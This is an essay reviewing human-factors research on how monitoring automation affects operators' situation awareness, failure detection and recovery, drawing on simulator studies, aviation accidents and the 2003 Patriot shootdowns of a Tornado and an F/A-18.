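Operators can't report what they haven't noticed, so someone who has missed an incoming aircraft may sincerely rate his awareness as excellent.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* collects comparisons that suggest this problem is common. A few studies found moderate correlations between SART and the probes, but most found no significant correlation. A scale made for train drivers did agree with SAGAT in the only study that compared them. Endsley's explanation is that self-ratings mostly reflect confidence and workload. People may also judge their awareness by the outcome, rating it higher after a success even if they understood little.

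One study measured confidence and knowledge separately using QUASA, in which participants answer factual questions about the situation and rate how sure they are of each answer. Participants with higher SART scores were more confident but less accurate. A single study can't establish that confident people generally know less, but the result casts doubt on SART as a measure of what people know.

Macquarie University's *Vehicle automation can leave drivers “out of the loop” and at risk* describes a 2025 simulator study by George Nasser, a doctoral candidate, and his colleagues. Participants drove about 6 kilometers in automated and non-automated modes. The researchers asked them to rate their own situation awareness and measured how far the car traveled before they reacted to hazards. These included hazards with some warning, such as another vehicle with its turn signal on, and surprises, such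 as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign.

Drivers rated their awareness higher under automation than when they drove manually. But under automation they recognized hazards significantly less well, and the car traveled farther before they reacted, both to anticipated hazards and to surprises. From the ratings alone, the experimenters would have concluded that automation improved awareness.

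Nasser attributes the mismatch to inaccurate mental models of what the automation does. He argues that as drivers trust the system more, they monitor it less and become less aware without realizing it. His worst-case example is a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, in which the driver had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was active. Neither the driver nor Autopilot responded to a truck crossing the road.

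The experiment supports the mismatch better than it supports this explanation. Reaction distance measures performance, and a driver who sees a pedestrian promptly may still need time to take over the controls. A freeze probe just before each hazard would have helped separate late noticing from late acting. The university's account also gives no sample size or effect size, so readers can't tell from it how large the gap was. Ben Morrison, a co-author, points out that pilots sometimes have several minutes to diagnose a problem and take over, while drivers have seconds. A Patriot crew facing a ballistic missile is more like the driver in this respect.

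## Do people who monitor automation recover more slowly than people who take part?

Often they do, but most of the evidence is about how quickly people notice a failure, which is only the first step in recovering from it. Curry and Gai divided the response to a failure into detecting, identifying and correcting it, according to *Is Something Wrong?*, Gawron's (2019) review of research on failure detection.

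A Patriot operator whose system is about to fire on a friendly jet can lose time at any of these stages.

### Watching an autopilot fail

Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, knew of only two earlier experiments that directly compared monitors with active controllers, and the two disagreed. Young reported in 1969 that monitors took two to five times as long as controllers to detect a change in a system. But Ephrath found in 1975 that participants in a simulated landing missed fewer failures, and noticed them sooner, on whichever part of the flying the autopilot was doing. He attributed this largely to the lighter workload.

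Wickens and Kessel suspected that workload might explain the disagreement. Their technical report, which has the same title as their better-known 1979 article, describes an experiment with five male students in basic flight training. The task was to keep a cursor on a target that wandered across a small screen. Each student steered the cursor with a hand control in the manual condition and watched a simulated autopilot steer it in the autopilot condition. The experimenters adjusted the autopilot for each student until its errors were about as large as his own, so he saw roughly the same quality of tracking in both conditions.

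In the "failure", the stick suddenly went from mainly setting the cursor's speed to mainly setting its acceleration, so the cursor behaved like a heavy object on ice, which keeps sliding after you stop pushing it. The student squeezed a trigger when he noticed the change. If he didn't do so within six seconds, the system went back to normal and the experimenters counted a miss.

After two days of practice, each student faced 30 failures in each of six conditions. He either controlled or monitored the cursor, with no second task, an easy one, or a harder version of it. The second task was to keep another, unstable cursor centered with the other hand.

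All five students responded more slowly when they were monitoring, and the difference was highly significant. Wickens and Kessel describe the manual condition as considerably faster and "only slightly less accurate". But averaging the five students' scores gives a surprisingly large gap in the share of failures they caught:

| Second task | Caught while controlling | Caught while monitoring |
|---|---|---|
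| None | 48% | 69% |
| Easy | 40% | 64% |
| Hard | 35% | 52% |

With no second task, every student caught more failures as a monitor than as a controller. Monitors also raised slightly more false alarms, in about 14 percent of the six-second intervals without a failure, compared with 12 percent for controllers. Wickens and Kessel call the difference in accuracy slight, partly because their measure accounts for false alarms. On that measure, only three of the five students were more accurate as monitors both with and without a second task.

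The misses also complicate the comparison of response times, because the averages include only detected failures. If controllers tend to notice a change at once or not at all, their average will be fast however many changes they miss. The timing data suggest that something like this happened. When students were controlling, detections rose steeply until a little over a second after the failure and then accumulated more slowly, whereas detections during monitoring accumulated more evenly. Controlling seemed to give students an early clue, but those who missed it could adapt to the new steering and keep the cursor close to the target, which left less error to see.

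Workload did not explain the disagreement between Young and Ephrath. Adding a second task worsened detection by about the same amount in both roles, and making that task harder had little further effect. Wickens and Kessel concluded that the kind of failure mattered more. In their experiment and Young's, a controller had to steer differently after the failure and could feel himself doing so. In Ephrath's, the failure was a gradual drift off course, which a pilot could correct without learning a new way to steer.

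Merat and colleagues summarize this research as showing that pilots who were out of the loop detected changes more slowly and recovered less well. In the 1977 experiment, however, squeezing the trigger automatically restored the normal system. Nobody had to diagnose the fault, and the monitors never took over the steering. The experiment measured detection, and it couldn't have recorded a delay longer than six seconds.

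### Does skill carry over from one role to the other?

The five students had alternated between controlling and monitoring, so what they learned in one role might have helped or hindered them in the other. Kessel and Wickens (1982) tested this with eighteen people in separate groups in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*. Their undated conference paper, *The Internal Model*, apparently describes the same experiment in more detail, though its abstract lists sixteen participants.

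The task and the failure were the same as before. One group controlled the cursor for three days and then monitored the autopilot for three. A second group did the reverse. A third monitored on all six days, to show how much people improved from monitoring practice alone.

This time the controllers were both faster and more accurate, so the result no longer depends on how speed is weighed against accuracy. Kessel and Wickens combined the two measures into a single score by multiplying accuracy by ten and subtracting the response time in seconds. They admit the weights are somewhat arbitrary. Accuracy ran from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection. A person with an accuracy of 0.90 who took 3 seconds would score 6, as would someone with 0.85 who took 2.5 seconds. On this score, the controllers' advantage was about five times as large as in the first experiment.

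The monitors scored almost the same as in the first experiment, while the controllers did much better. Kessel and Wickens thought that the students who alternated had come to rely on what they saw on the screen, and so paid too little attention to the feel of the controls. This is plausible, but they were comparing experiments with different people and amounts of practice.

People who started as controllers became better monitors than beginners. The third group had no such advantage after three days of earlier monitoring, so general familiarity with the laboratory is a poor explanation. People who switched from monitoring to controlling initially did better than newcomers, but this advantage had disappeared by the second experimental day, and the overall difference was not statistically significant.

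If this asymmetry holds outside the laboratory, an operator who learned to fight the battle by hand could bring useful knowledge to automatic mode. One who has only ever watched would have less of that knowledge and would not gain it by watching longer. The evidence is thin, since each group had only about six people. They were also learning how a cursor responds to a stick, which is very different from learning to recognize a damaged friendly aircraft.

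### When the monitors did better

Some of the best evidence against a general monitoring deficit comes from professional pilots. In an experiment by Ephrath and Curry (1977), reviewed by Gawron, 15 pilots made simulator landings with no outside visibility. They either flew manually, let the autopilot fly, or controlled one axis of the aircraft while the autopilot controlled the other. They took longer to detect failures on an axis they were flying themselves than on an automated one. They also missed some failures on the manual axis but none on the automated axis.

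Parasuraman and colleagues, also in Gawron's review, found nearly the opposite. Their participants did tracking and fuel-management tasks by hand, and either checked an engine display themselves or monitored automation that checked it for them. They detected 70 percent of engine malfunctions when checking the display themselves and less than 40 percent when monitoring the automation. Pilots still detected less than 60 percent.

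Rouse suggested in 1981 that controlling helps when it gives the operator clues to the failure and leaves him enough attention to use them, and that otherwise it only adds work. This fits Wickens and Kessel's cursor task, where controlling gave an immediate clue, and Ephrath and Curry's landings, where it kept the pilot's hands and eyes busy. It also fits Parasuraman's engine task, where the person checking the engine by hand was already looking at the right display. But Rouse proposed the rule to reconcile results he already knew, so its agreement with those earlier results is not an independent test.

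How well monitors detect a failure also depends heavily on its type. In a 1968 study by Vreuls and colleagues, pilots on simulated final approaches missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot stopped working, but only 5 of 216 in which it pushed the aircraft slowly off course. Without a caution light, they took an average of 15.7 seconds to detect the first kind of failure and 7.2 seconds to detect the second. Failures that cause no visible change at first are harder to detect, and a caution light reduced the number of misses.

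A Patriot operator in semi-automatic mode doesn't steer anything, so he can't feel a change through a control stick. Any advantage he has over someone who only watches comes from having to authorize each engagement. That makes him more like Parasuraman's engine checker than Wickens and Kessel's tracker. But in a heavy raid, with a dozen engagements to authorize, he may be more like Ephrath and Curry's pilots, and a colleague who is only watching might notice a friendly jet before he does.

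### Deciding without the expert system

Endsley and Kiris's 1995 experiment is a closer test of how people respond once they know that the automation has failed. Participants made navigation decisions with help from an expert system, a program that uses stored rules to recommend a choice. The conditions ranged from fully manual to fully automated. The expert system then failed, and the experimenters measured how long participants took to decide without it.

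The automated conditions lowered situation awareness, and people with low awareness decided more slowly after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept, and researchers later used this result to argue for partial automation.

A problem from an earlier study by the same pair illustrates how this might happen. In *Information Presentation for Expert Systems in Future Fighter Aircraft*, Endsley and Kiris (1993) asked participants to imagine a driver who is running late and can afford only four gallons of gas. The freeway takes 2 hours 10 minutes but uses 4.2 gallons. A highway takes 2 hours 30 minutes and uses 3.2 gallons, and a smaller road takes over three hours and uses 3.0. The expert system gave the highway a 63 percent probability of being the best choice.

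Someone working alone has to notice that the freeway uses too much gas and then compare the other two roads, while someone following the expert system can look for the highest percentage. After ten such problems, both may have chosen the right road every time, but only the person working alone has practiced the comparison. If the percentages disappear on the eleventh problem, the person who relied on them has to start weighing gas against time and will probably take longer.

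The 1995 result is therefore better evidence of slower diagnosis and choice than of slower detection. It is weaker evidence that lost awareness caused the delay, because people who had stopped working through the problems would probably have lower awareness and decide more slowly anyway. Decision time also doesn't measure decision quality, and a person who takes three seconds longer to pick the right road has recovered better than one who quickly picks the wrong one.

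In a 2000 study by Kerstholt and Passenier, reviewed by Gawron, thirty maritime students diagnosed disturbances in a simulated ship's systems. Some had an interactive aid that required them to enter values from the affected subsystems, while others had one that made the diagnosis by itself. Both aids gave the same advice, but students using the fully automated one took more incorrect actions. After the experimenters removed the aids, students who had used the interactive one tackled problems in a more structured way.

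The incorrect actions happened while the aid was still working, so they don't measure recovery from its loss. The difference between the groups after the aid was lost does measure recovery, but it was a difference in the students' method, which may not have made them faster or more often correct. Both groups had also been using automation, so the experiment compares two ways of involving an operator and has no group that had always worked unaided.

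### Taking back control

Measuring return-to-manual performance directly requires giving participants the whole task back. Kaber and Endsley did this with 30 university students in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*. The students eliminated colored boxes that drifted toward the center of a display. The study used ten levels of automation, from none to complete. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the simulation returned the task to manual control three times, at random moments, for a minute each time.

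This design measures an operator's performance in the first minute after resuming manual control. But a student who spent five seconds reorienting himself and then performed normally would lose only about 8 percent of that minute, and his score might barely change. Scoring the whole minute together is reasonable in a game about colored boxes, because he can make up some of the loss. If an operator's actions in the first five seconds determine whether a missile launches, the experimenter needs to score those seconds separately.

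In *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, Schwarz, Brown and colleagues put 20 people in a moving-base driving simulator for two half-hour highway drives. While the car drove itself, the participants answered trivia questions on a tablet. The car asked them to take over 5, 10 or 30 seconds before events such as a slow vehicle ahead or a highway exit. After physically taking control, they needed another 15 to 25 seconds to return to normal driving.

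Schwarz and colleagues also cite a test-track study in which drivers responded to an urgent takeover alert in a little over two seconds. Drivers can evidently put their hands on the wheel long before they are driving well, so measuring only the time until they first touch the controls would miss most of the recovery.

But the trivia players were not monitoring the car, so their slow recovery may reflect distraction more than automation. The experiment also lacked a comparison drive in which people did the same maneuvers after driving manually throughout. And the car always issued a warning, so drivers never had to notice for themselves that they needed to act. A crew watching its displays might recover faster than these drivers, but without a warning it might not start to recover at all.

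The evidence on drivers was still in dispute when Merat and colleagues reviewed it in 2018. They wrote that people commonly claimed automation would impair drivers' ability to intervene, "but currently without concrete evidence". That seems a little harsh, since Schwarz and colleagues had already cited an experiment in which drivers reacted significantly more slowly to a critical event under automation than when driving manually. Their comment is still a fair warning against assuming that everyone who lets go of the wheel suffers the same deficit.

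### Would a real crew do better or worse?

Most of these participants were students. Parasuraman's pilots may have done better, but they still missed over 40 percent of the malfunctions. Experience can also change how people use automation. When Endsley and Kiris gave simulated expert advice to 45 Air Force pilots and 45 students in 1993, the two groups differed significantly in how they used the system's stated confidence. Nothing failed in that study, so we can't tell from it which group would have recovered better. But the difference makes it risky to apply a result from students to pilots, or to missile crews, without checking.

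Failures are also much more frequent in the laboratory than in real operations. Wickens and Kessel's practice trials lasted 150 seconds and contained four or six failures, or one every 25 to 38 seconds. The students knew that failures were coming, had seen demonstrations, and had been told to find as many as they could. An air-defense operator may watch for hours without a misclassification, and has other things to think about. If rare failures and long watches make monitors less attentive, as vigilance research would suggest, the short experiments understate the problem.

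People took much longer to handle autopilot failures in more realistic simulations. In a 1996 study by Beringer, included in Gawron's review, 29 pilots faced several kinds of malfunction. They took 21 to 85 seconds to respond when the aircraft's nose moved slowly up or down, and 12 to 54 seconds when the aircraft rolled more obviously. The study had no manual group, so it doesn't show how much of this time was due to automation. But all of these responses would have counted as misses under Wickens and Kessel's six-second limit.

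An experimenter can surprise each participant with only one failure, because after that everyone expects another. With only one failure per person, a few odd responses can dominate the result. If eleven people in a group of twelve respond in 5 seconds and one inattentive person takes 41, the average is 8 seconds, which is not close to anyone's actual time. Kaber and Endsley's repeated returns to manual control give steadier averages, but the students had good reason to expect them after the first few. For a weapon crew, averages from either design could be misleading, because the inattentive person may matter most.

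Many experiments automate a whole task and leave the operator with little else to do. Hancock (2014), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance*, divided the work in a way that looks more like a weapon crew's. Twelve professional pilots flew a simulation in which they had to track, monitor and attack targets. In the fully automated condition, the computer found the target, identified it and released the weapon without any input from the pilot, who still tracked and monitored by hand. An operator who is out of the targeting loop but busy with two other tasks has less time to watch the targeting than someone who only monitors the automation, but he is also less likely to be bored.

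### Detection, diagnosis or action?

Slower detection has the best support of the three. Young found it, and Wickens and Kessel found it twice, with controllers and monitors facing identical failures. Ephrath and Curry's pilots are a serious exception, so the claim should be narrowed to say that monitors detect a failure later when manual control would have given them a clue to it and would not have taken up all their attention.

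The evidence for slower diagnosis relies more heavily on Endsley and Kiris's 1995 experiment, with some support from the maritime students' results. The claim that monitoring leads to worse action has the least support. The drivers had poor control for 15 to 25 seconds, but without a comparison to manual driving, we can't tell how much of that was due to being out of the loop.

Air-defense crews may have more trouble with diagnosis than this ranking suggests. In Wickens and Kessel's experiment, the cursor moved differently after a failure, so an alert student could notice the change without knowing its cause. When Patriot misclassifies a friendly jet, the display can look just as it would for a real enemy. The operator then has no separate sign of failure and has to assess the track himself to discover the mistake.

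## Why does monitoring weaken awareness?

An operator who has to judge a track himself can fail even when the relevant facts are on his screen. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss of awareness under automation to vigilance and complacency problems, a shift from active to passive processing of information, and changes in the feedback operators receive. In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a talk on cockpit automation, Endsley also blamed poor understanding of the automation. All of these can contribute to the same accident, but they are expected to cause problems under different conditions, so experiments can partly separate them.

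### Waiting for something rare

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching for blips from German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, but they missed more blips the longer they watched, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review about tank crews. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his Clock Test, people watched a pointer that moved in single steps and reported its occasional double steps. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. Later studies found that this decline, called the vigilance decrement, is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and that at least half of it comes in the first 15.

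According to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the research, Mackworth also found that a telephone call or a half-hour break could reduce or remove the decrement, and that urging people to concentrate had no effect.

What declines is less clear. Signal detection theory separates an observer's sensitivity, meaning how well he can tell a signal from a non-signal, from his criterion, meaning how sure he has to be before he reports one. An operator checking for tracks that the system has misclassified might flag 84 of every 100 at the start of his watch and only 69 an hour later. The table gives three possible reasons for the drop, with invented figures that follow the theory's usual equations.

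| What has changed | Misclassified tracks he flags | Correct tracks he flags by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (start of watch) | 84 of 100 | 16 of 100 |
| He wants to be surer before speaking up | 69 of 100 | 7 of 100 |
| He is worse at telling the tracks apart | 69 of 100 | 16 of 100 |
| His mind is elsewhere 18 percent of the time | 69 of 100 | 13 of 100 |

In many experiments, people seem to become more cautious about reporting targets as they keep monitoring. In 1969, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report when one disk was slightly larger. Sensitivity held steady over the session, but people became more reluctant to report a target, especially when targets were rare. Other researchers have found real losses of sensitivity, mostly in very demanding tasks. Mind wandering complicates both findings because someone who isn't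 attending reports nothing, and an analyst who applies the standard formulas would conclude that he had become both more cautious and less sensitive.

This predicts that on a quiet night, a radar operator who has queried dozens of tracks and found them all correctly classified will want more evidence before he queries the next one. That is sensible given the odds, but a friendly pilot could be killed if the next track is misclassified.

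A Patriot display is much busier than Mackworth's clock, though, and the evidence on busy displays conflicts. Jerison asked people to watch three displays at once and found that their performance declined from the first signal. Adams and his associates had people watch between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline, although detection was far from perfect throughout. Practice may also help. Fisk and Schneider trained people over several hundred trials until they could detect certain targets almost effortlessly, and their detection of those targets did not decline. A crew probably could not get that much practice at spotting misclassified friends, since each case looks different.

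### Trusting what behaves the same way every day

Complacency means checking automation less than its reliability warrants. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested whether people stop checking automation that never varies. Twenty-four adults did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while a computer monitored four gauges. The computer corrected most of the sixteen faults in each ten-minute block, and the participant had ten seconds to catch each one it missed.

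In the constant condition, the computer caught the same number of faults in every block, 14 for some participants and 9 for others. In the variable condition, the number alternated between 14 and 9. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes. After that, the variable group caught significantly more of the faults the computer missed, passing 80 percent after the fourth block, while the constant group's detection rate stayed low. The experimenters then switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes. The constant group improved but still caught fewer faults than the variable group.

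Whether the constant automation caught 14 or 9 of the 16 faults in each block made no significant difference. If the problem were ordinary vigilance, people who faced seven missed faults per block should have done better than people who faced two, because frequent signals are easier to detect. It would also be unreasonable to trust a computer that misses seven faults in sixteen. The automation's consistency seems to have mattered more than how many faults it caught, although each subgroup probably had only about six people, too few to rule out a real difference.

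*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments of this kind with 40 people. The disadvantage of constant reliability appeared after about 20 minutes. But when people only had to watch the gauges, they caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied.

Vigilance research therefore suggests worrying about a crew with too little to do, and complacency research about one with too much. A crew that watches an empty sky for hours and then has to handle a raid could have both problems in one shift. The complacency experiments also predict that operators will check classifications least after the system has behaved uniformly for a long time, and more carefully after they have seen its performance vary.

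However, "complacency" is an interpretation. The 1992 experiment recorded missed failures but not how often people looked at the gauges, and nobody calculated how often a sensible person would have looked. The experimenters also told everyone to focus on the other two tasks. That instruction may explain some of the misses, but it can't explain the difference between the groups, because they all received it.

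### Watching decisions instead of making them

Even a rested and skeptical operator may understand little of what the automation is doing. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was "most likely responsible" for the lower awareness in their experiment. This fits their finding that people who kept more control lost less awareness. Participants also had navigation decisions to consider, so boredom is a less plausible explanation than it would be on a night watch.

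The experiment doesn't fully isolate the cause, because someone who has to choose between options probably also examines them more closely. A cleaner test would show two groups the same information for the same length of time and ask only one group to make the decisions.

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist who studied industrial process control, gives a reason to expect a difference. She cites memory research in which people remembered material better the more they had processed its meaning. She concludes, with some discomfort, that a display so clear that it requires no thought might teach an operator very little about the process.

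According to Bainbridge, an operator in control keeps in mind the results of predictions and decisions he has already made, rather than raw readings, and these results take time to build up. Plant operators who controlled a process manually might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Giving an operator who is only monitoring something to do does not build the same awareness. Some plants required operators to keep a written log so that they would pay attention, but she points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

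Authorizing engagements in semi-automatic mode could become like keeping that log. An operator who presses the button whenever the system recommends it takes part in every engagement without working out anything about the tracks. The passive processing explanation predicts that he will do well on queries about what was on the screen but badly on queries about what it meant, even in the first ten minutes of his watch.

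Some evidence points the other way. Johannsen and Rouse found that pilots reported planning less deeply when an autopilot was handling abnormal conditions outside the aircraft, but more deeply during emergencies in the aircraft itself. They suggested that in an emergency the autopilot freed the pilots to think. Automating one task can therefore make a person more active in another, if they use the freed time and the other task is the one that matters.

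### When the automation hides the problem

A person controlling a system by hand gets cues that a person monitoring it does not, such as the feel of the stick in Wickens and Kessel's experiment. Automation can also hide a failure that develops slowly, because it corrects for each small change before anyone sees an effect.

Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 that gradually lost power in one engine while the autopilot compensated with the rudder. The pilot was unaware of the problem until the autopilot failed. The jet then stalled and fell thousands of feet, and the crew recovered it only seconds before it would have hit the ocean.

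If the failing engine requires one more degree of rudder each minute and the autopilot can apply 15 degrees, the heading on the pilot's display doesn't change for 15 minutes. A pilot who checks it every ten seconds during that time learns nothing about the engine from it. A pilot flying by hand would have to push harder on the pedal every minute, and would surely wonder why long before the 15 minutes were up.

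A radar display could similarly hide the evidence behind a classification. If a track carries the same symbol whether the evidence for "hostile" is overwhelming or barely sufficient, the crew can't see that evidence weaken as new data arrive. This would affect attentive and inattentive operators equally, because watching the screen more closely wouldn't reveal the change.

### Misunderstanding the machine

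Supervisors also have to know which state the automation is in and what it will do next. HindSight (2024), an aviation-safety magazine, describes the great effort airlines put into teaching pilots these states and the transitions between them, such as the point where a climbing aircraft levels off at its assigned altitude. Endsley says pilots still misjudge the automation's state or its next action because the systems are complex, the displays don't make mode changes stand out, and some modes are so rare that pilots hardly ever see them.

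Her examples are accidents, including the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg. The aircraft may have crashed because the crew entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. At 150 knots, a 3.3-degree descent loses a little under 900 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have descended almost four times as fast as they intended.

Before the crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, the crew wanted to fly to the Rozo beacon, which their chart marked with the letter R. They entered R, but in the flight computer's database that letter meant Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá. The aircraft turned away from Cali. The crew took more than a minute to notice the turn and spent several more trying to work out what had happened. They turned back toward their course but kept descending, and showed no sign of knowing how close the terrain was. The computer was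 in the right mode and carried out the command they had entered, so their failure to understand the automation went beyond confusion about its mode.

Accidents like these show that experienced crews can become confused in this way, but they can't show how common the confusion is or how much it contributed to the accidents. Both crews were also flying a real approach, during which they could have made many other mistakes.

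A Patriot operator who believes the system is in semi-automatic mode, and so takes his time over a doubtful track, lets the missile launch if the system is actually in automatic mode. He could make this mistake in the first minute of a watch, while wide awake and looking at the right track.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge combined these causes into one argument. Designers consider operators unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. The operator must do the tasks nobody knew how to automate, monitor the automation, and take over if it fails. People are poor at monitoring, and they can take over well only if they already know what the process is doing, which they learn by controlling it. Automation therefore gives the operator a task that "is only possible for someone who is in on-line control".

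The argument has been influential. In a 2017 tribute also titled *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch counted 1,800 scholarly works citing the original paper by November 2016. Strauch, who had retired from the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board, points to later accidents as evidence that the problems described in the original paper remain unresolved. Accidents can illustrate the argument, but they are a poor test of its steps, which vary in strength.

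She overstates the first step of her argument when she cites Mackworth and calls it "humanly impossible" to monitor for unlikely faults for more than about half an hour. Mackworth's observers became only somewhat worse at detecting signals, and some later observers of complex displays hardly declined at all. But her argument doesn't depend on the stronger claim, because even a modest rise in missed signals is serious when any of them may be a friendly aircraft.

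She also argues that if a computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, the person can't check its decisions as it makes them. This is true if checking means repeating the calculation, but an operator can sometimes check an answer against different evidence. He can't recompute a track's classification in 20 seconds, but he may know that aircraft are due back from a strike at that hour, which is information the computer may not have.

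Her claim that control keeps people informed is more persuasive, but it has exceptions, including one she reports. Ephrath and Young found that people performed better by hand when controlling a single, simple process, but better overall with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator.

Operators take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual. They are likely to have neither, especially if their skills have faded.

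Bainbridge also wrote that a process that can fail within seconds and without warning needs a reliable automatic response. If nobody can provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, nobody should build the process. This rule fits an air-defense battery badly because a battery that holds its fire may let a ballistic missile through, whereas a plant can often shut down safely.

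### Can anyone tell when an operator has drifted off?

Researchers have looked for signs of the state itself, rather than waiting for a missed signal. In 1958, Jenkins had people watch a clock like Mackworth's and press buttons whenever a light flashed. Over time, they responded more slowly to the lights and missed more of the clock's signals. They did best on the clock when they responded quickly to the lights. A 30-second break every five minutes greatly reduced both declines.

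Reaction time on a side task can therefore roughly indicate alertness, but it would be a poor measure of the other causes. A complacent operator who is busy with other tracks might respond to a flashing light at once, and so might one who is mistaken about the mode.

Brain recordings that only distinguish monitoring from active work are similarly limited. Even a detector that identified lost awareness itself with the same 76 percent accuracy would raise many false alarms. If an operator lacked awareness for 10 minutes in every 100, it would correctly flag about 8 of those minutes but wrongly flag about 22 of the other 90.

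### What could a better design remove?

Better design can help most with lost feedback and mode confusion, because the display and control logic cause much of both. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously" and to report unusual movements even while correcting for them. A radar display could similarly show how strong the evidence for a classification is and make the current mode unmistakable. Crews would still need training to understand why the system behaves as it does.

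Alarms can do some of the watching for people, but only for faults that designers foresaw, and somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. In 1987 an MD-80 crashed on takeoff at Detroit with its flaps and slats wrongly set, after the automatic warning that the crew relied on failed to sound. Kaber and Endsley report that all but one of the people involved died. A misclassified jet is even harder to catch with an alarm, because a system that could reliably warn of its own mistake could also correct it.

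Varying the automation's reliability might reduce complacency, but Bainbridge warned against adding failures artificially because operators would stop trusting the system. It would also leave more faults for the person to catch. In the 1992 study, variable automation caught an average of 11.5 of the 16 faults. If the person caught 80 percent of the rest, the two together would catch about 15. Automation that always caught 14 would do equally well if the person monitoring it noticed just over half of what it missed. The gain is too small to justify making a weapon less accurate, although trainers could vary the system's reliability in a simulator.

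Passive processing is the hardest cause to remove by design, because the remedy is to return some of the thinking to the operator. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where operators on the night shift switched the process to manual unless managers were present. A plant may have time for manual control, but a battery facing a salvo of ballistic missiles may not, and its crew would have to rely on whatever they had worked out before the raid began.

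## What has happened to air-defense crews in automatic mode?

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly jets. The crews that fired had little time to assess the situation, and in both cases someone else probably had information that would have saved the aircraft.

### A jet that looked like a missile

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending toward its base, killing both men aboard. The crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their display showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions, heading straight at them. The aircraft did not reply to the coded IFF (identification friend or foe) query, and the rules of engagement allowed the battery to fire on an anti-radiation missile in self-defense. This account comes from the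 British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the RAF's own inquiry.

The crew had about a minute to decide. The system had only matched the track to a list of criteria, but they believed it had recognized a missile. The criteria were broad because they had to cover anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the Tornado's flight profile met them as it began its descent. The RAF board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

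One of those criteria was the lack of an IFF reply, so anyone in the van who took the missing reply as confirmation of the symbol was counting the same evidence twice.

The battery could send the encrypted IFF query but not the simpler one that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded the codes for it. The board counted this as a contributory factor, but it may not have made a difference. The board also thought that the Tornado's IFF had most likely lost power without any warning in the cockpit, in which case the aircraft might not have answered either query.

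Asking battalion headquarters would have been more useful, but the crew could reach it only through a radio relay with a neighboring battery because their own battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The board thought that a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

They could also have waited. The board concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed. But the crew had no way to know this, and if the track had been a real missile, waiting could have killed them. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice with false alarms.

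The British summary omits the firing mode. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, writes that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement of a misidentified track. CSET doesn't specify which incidents, but Hawley places the batteries in the other shootdown in automatic mode, which leaves the Tornado. If that is right, a person approved the engagement of the Tornado, so its loss is evidence about trusting the system's classification and provides little evidence about automatic firing.

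### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado, units in automatic mode kept their launchers on standby as a precaution. Launcher status and engagement mode are separate settings, and what happens to a track classified as a ballistic missile depends on both:

| Engagement mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | No launch until an operator authorizes it |
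| Automatic | No launch | Launch unless an operator stops it |

Later in the campaign, the system reported an incoming ballistic missile. The track later turned out to be false, a product of electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at the battalion station gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so his order moved them from the bottom left of the table to the bottom right, and the first available launcher fired. In semi-automatic mode, the same order would have moved them along the top row, and no launcher would have fired until somebody authorized a shot.

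The missile was a PAC-3, which uses its own seeker in the last part of its flight and destroys a target by hitting it. The seeker found a U.S. Navy F/A-18; there was no ballistic missile. The two shootdowns killed three people in all.

Hawley thinks the director either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot in the heat of the moment. The battery crews presumably knew their own mode but had no particular reason to suspect the director didn't. Each side could understand its own job correctly and still misunderstand the order. Stanton's idea of awareness spread across a system describes this failure well, because one station lacked a fact that it needed and another station had.

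The improvised precaution could also mislead crews. Units were using launcher status to control consent to fire, so bringing a launcher to "ready" gave permission to engage, though the word suggested only preparation. The Army later replaced this practice with a feature called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). When Weapon Safe is on, an operator must explicitly consent to each engagement, so readying a launcher no longer gives it permission to fire.

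An Army board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after launch, when the board believed he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. The evidence may well have been there, but the director would have had only a few moments to find it after a launch he hadn't expected, while still believing that a ballistic missile was on its way.

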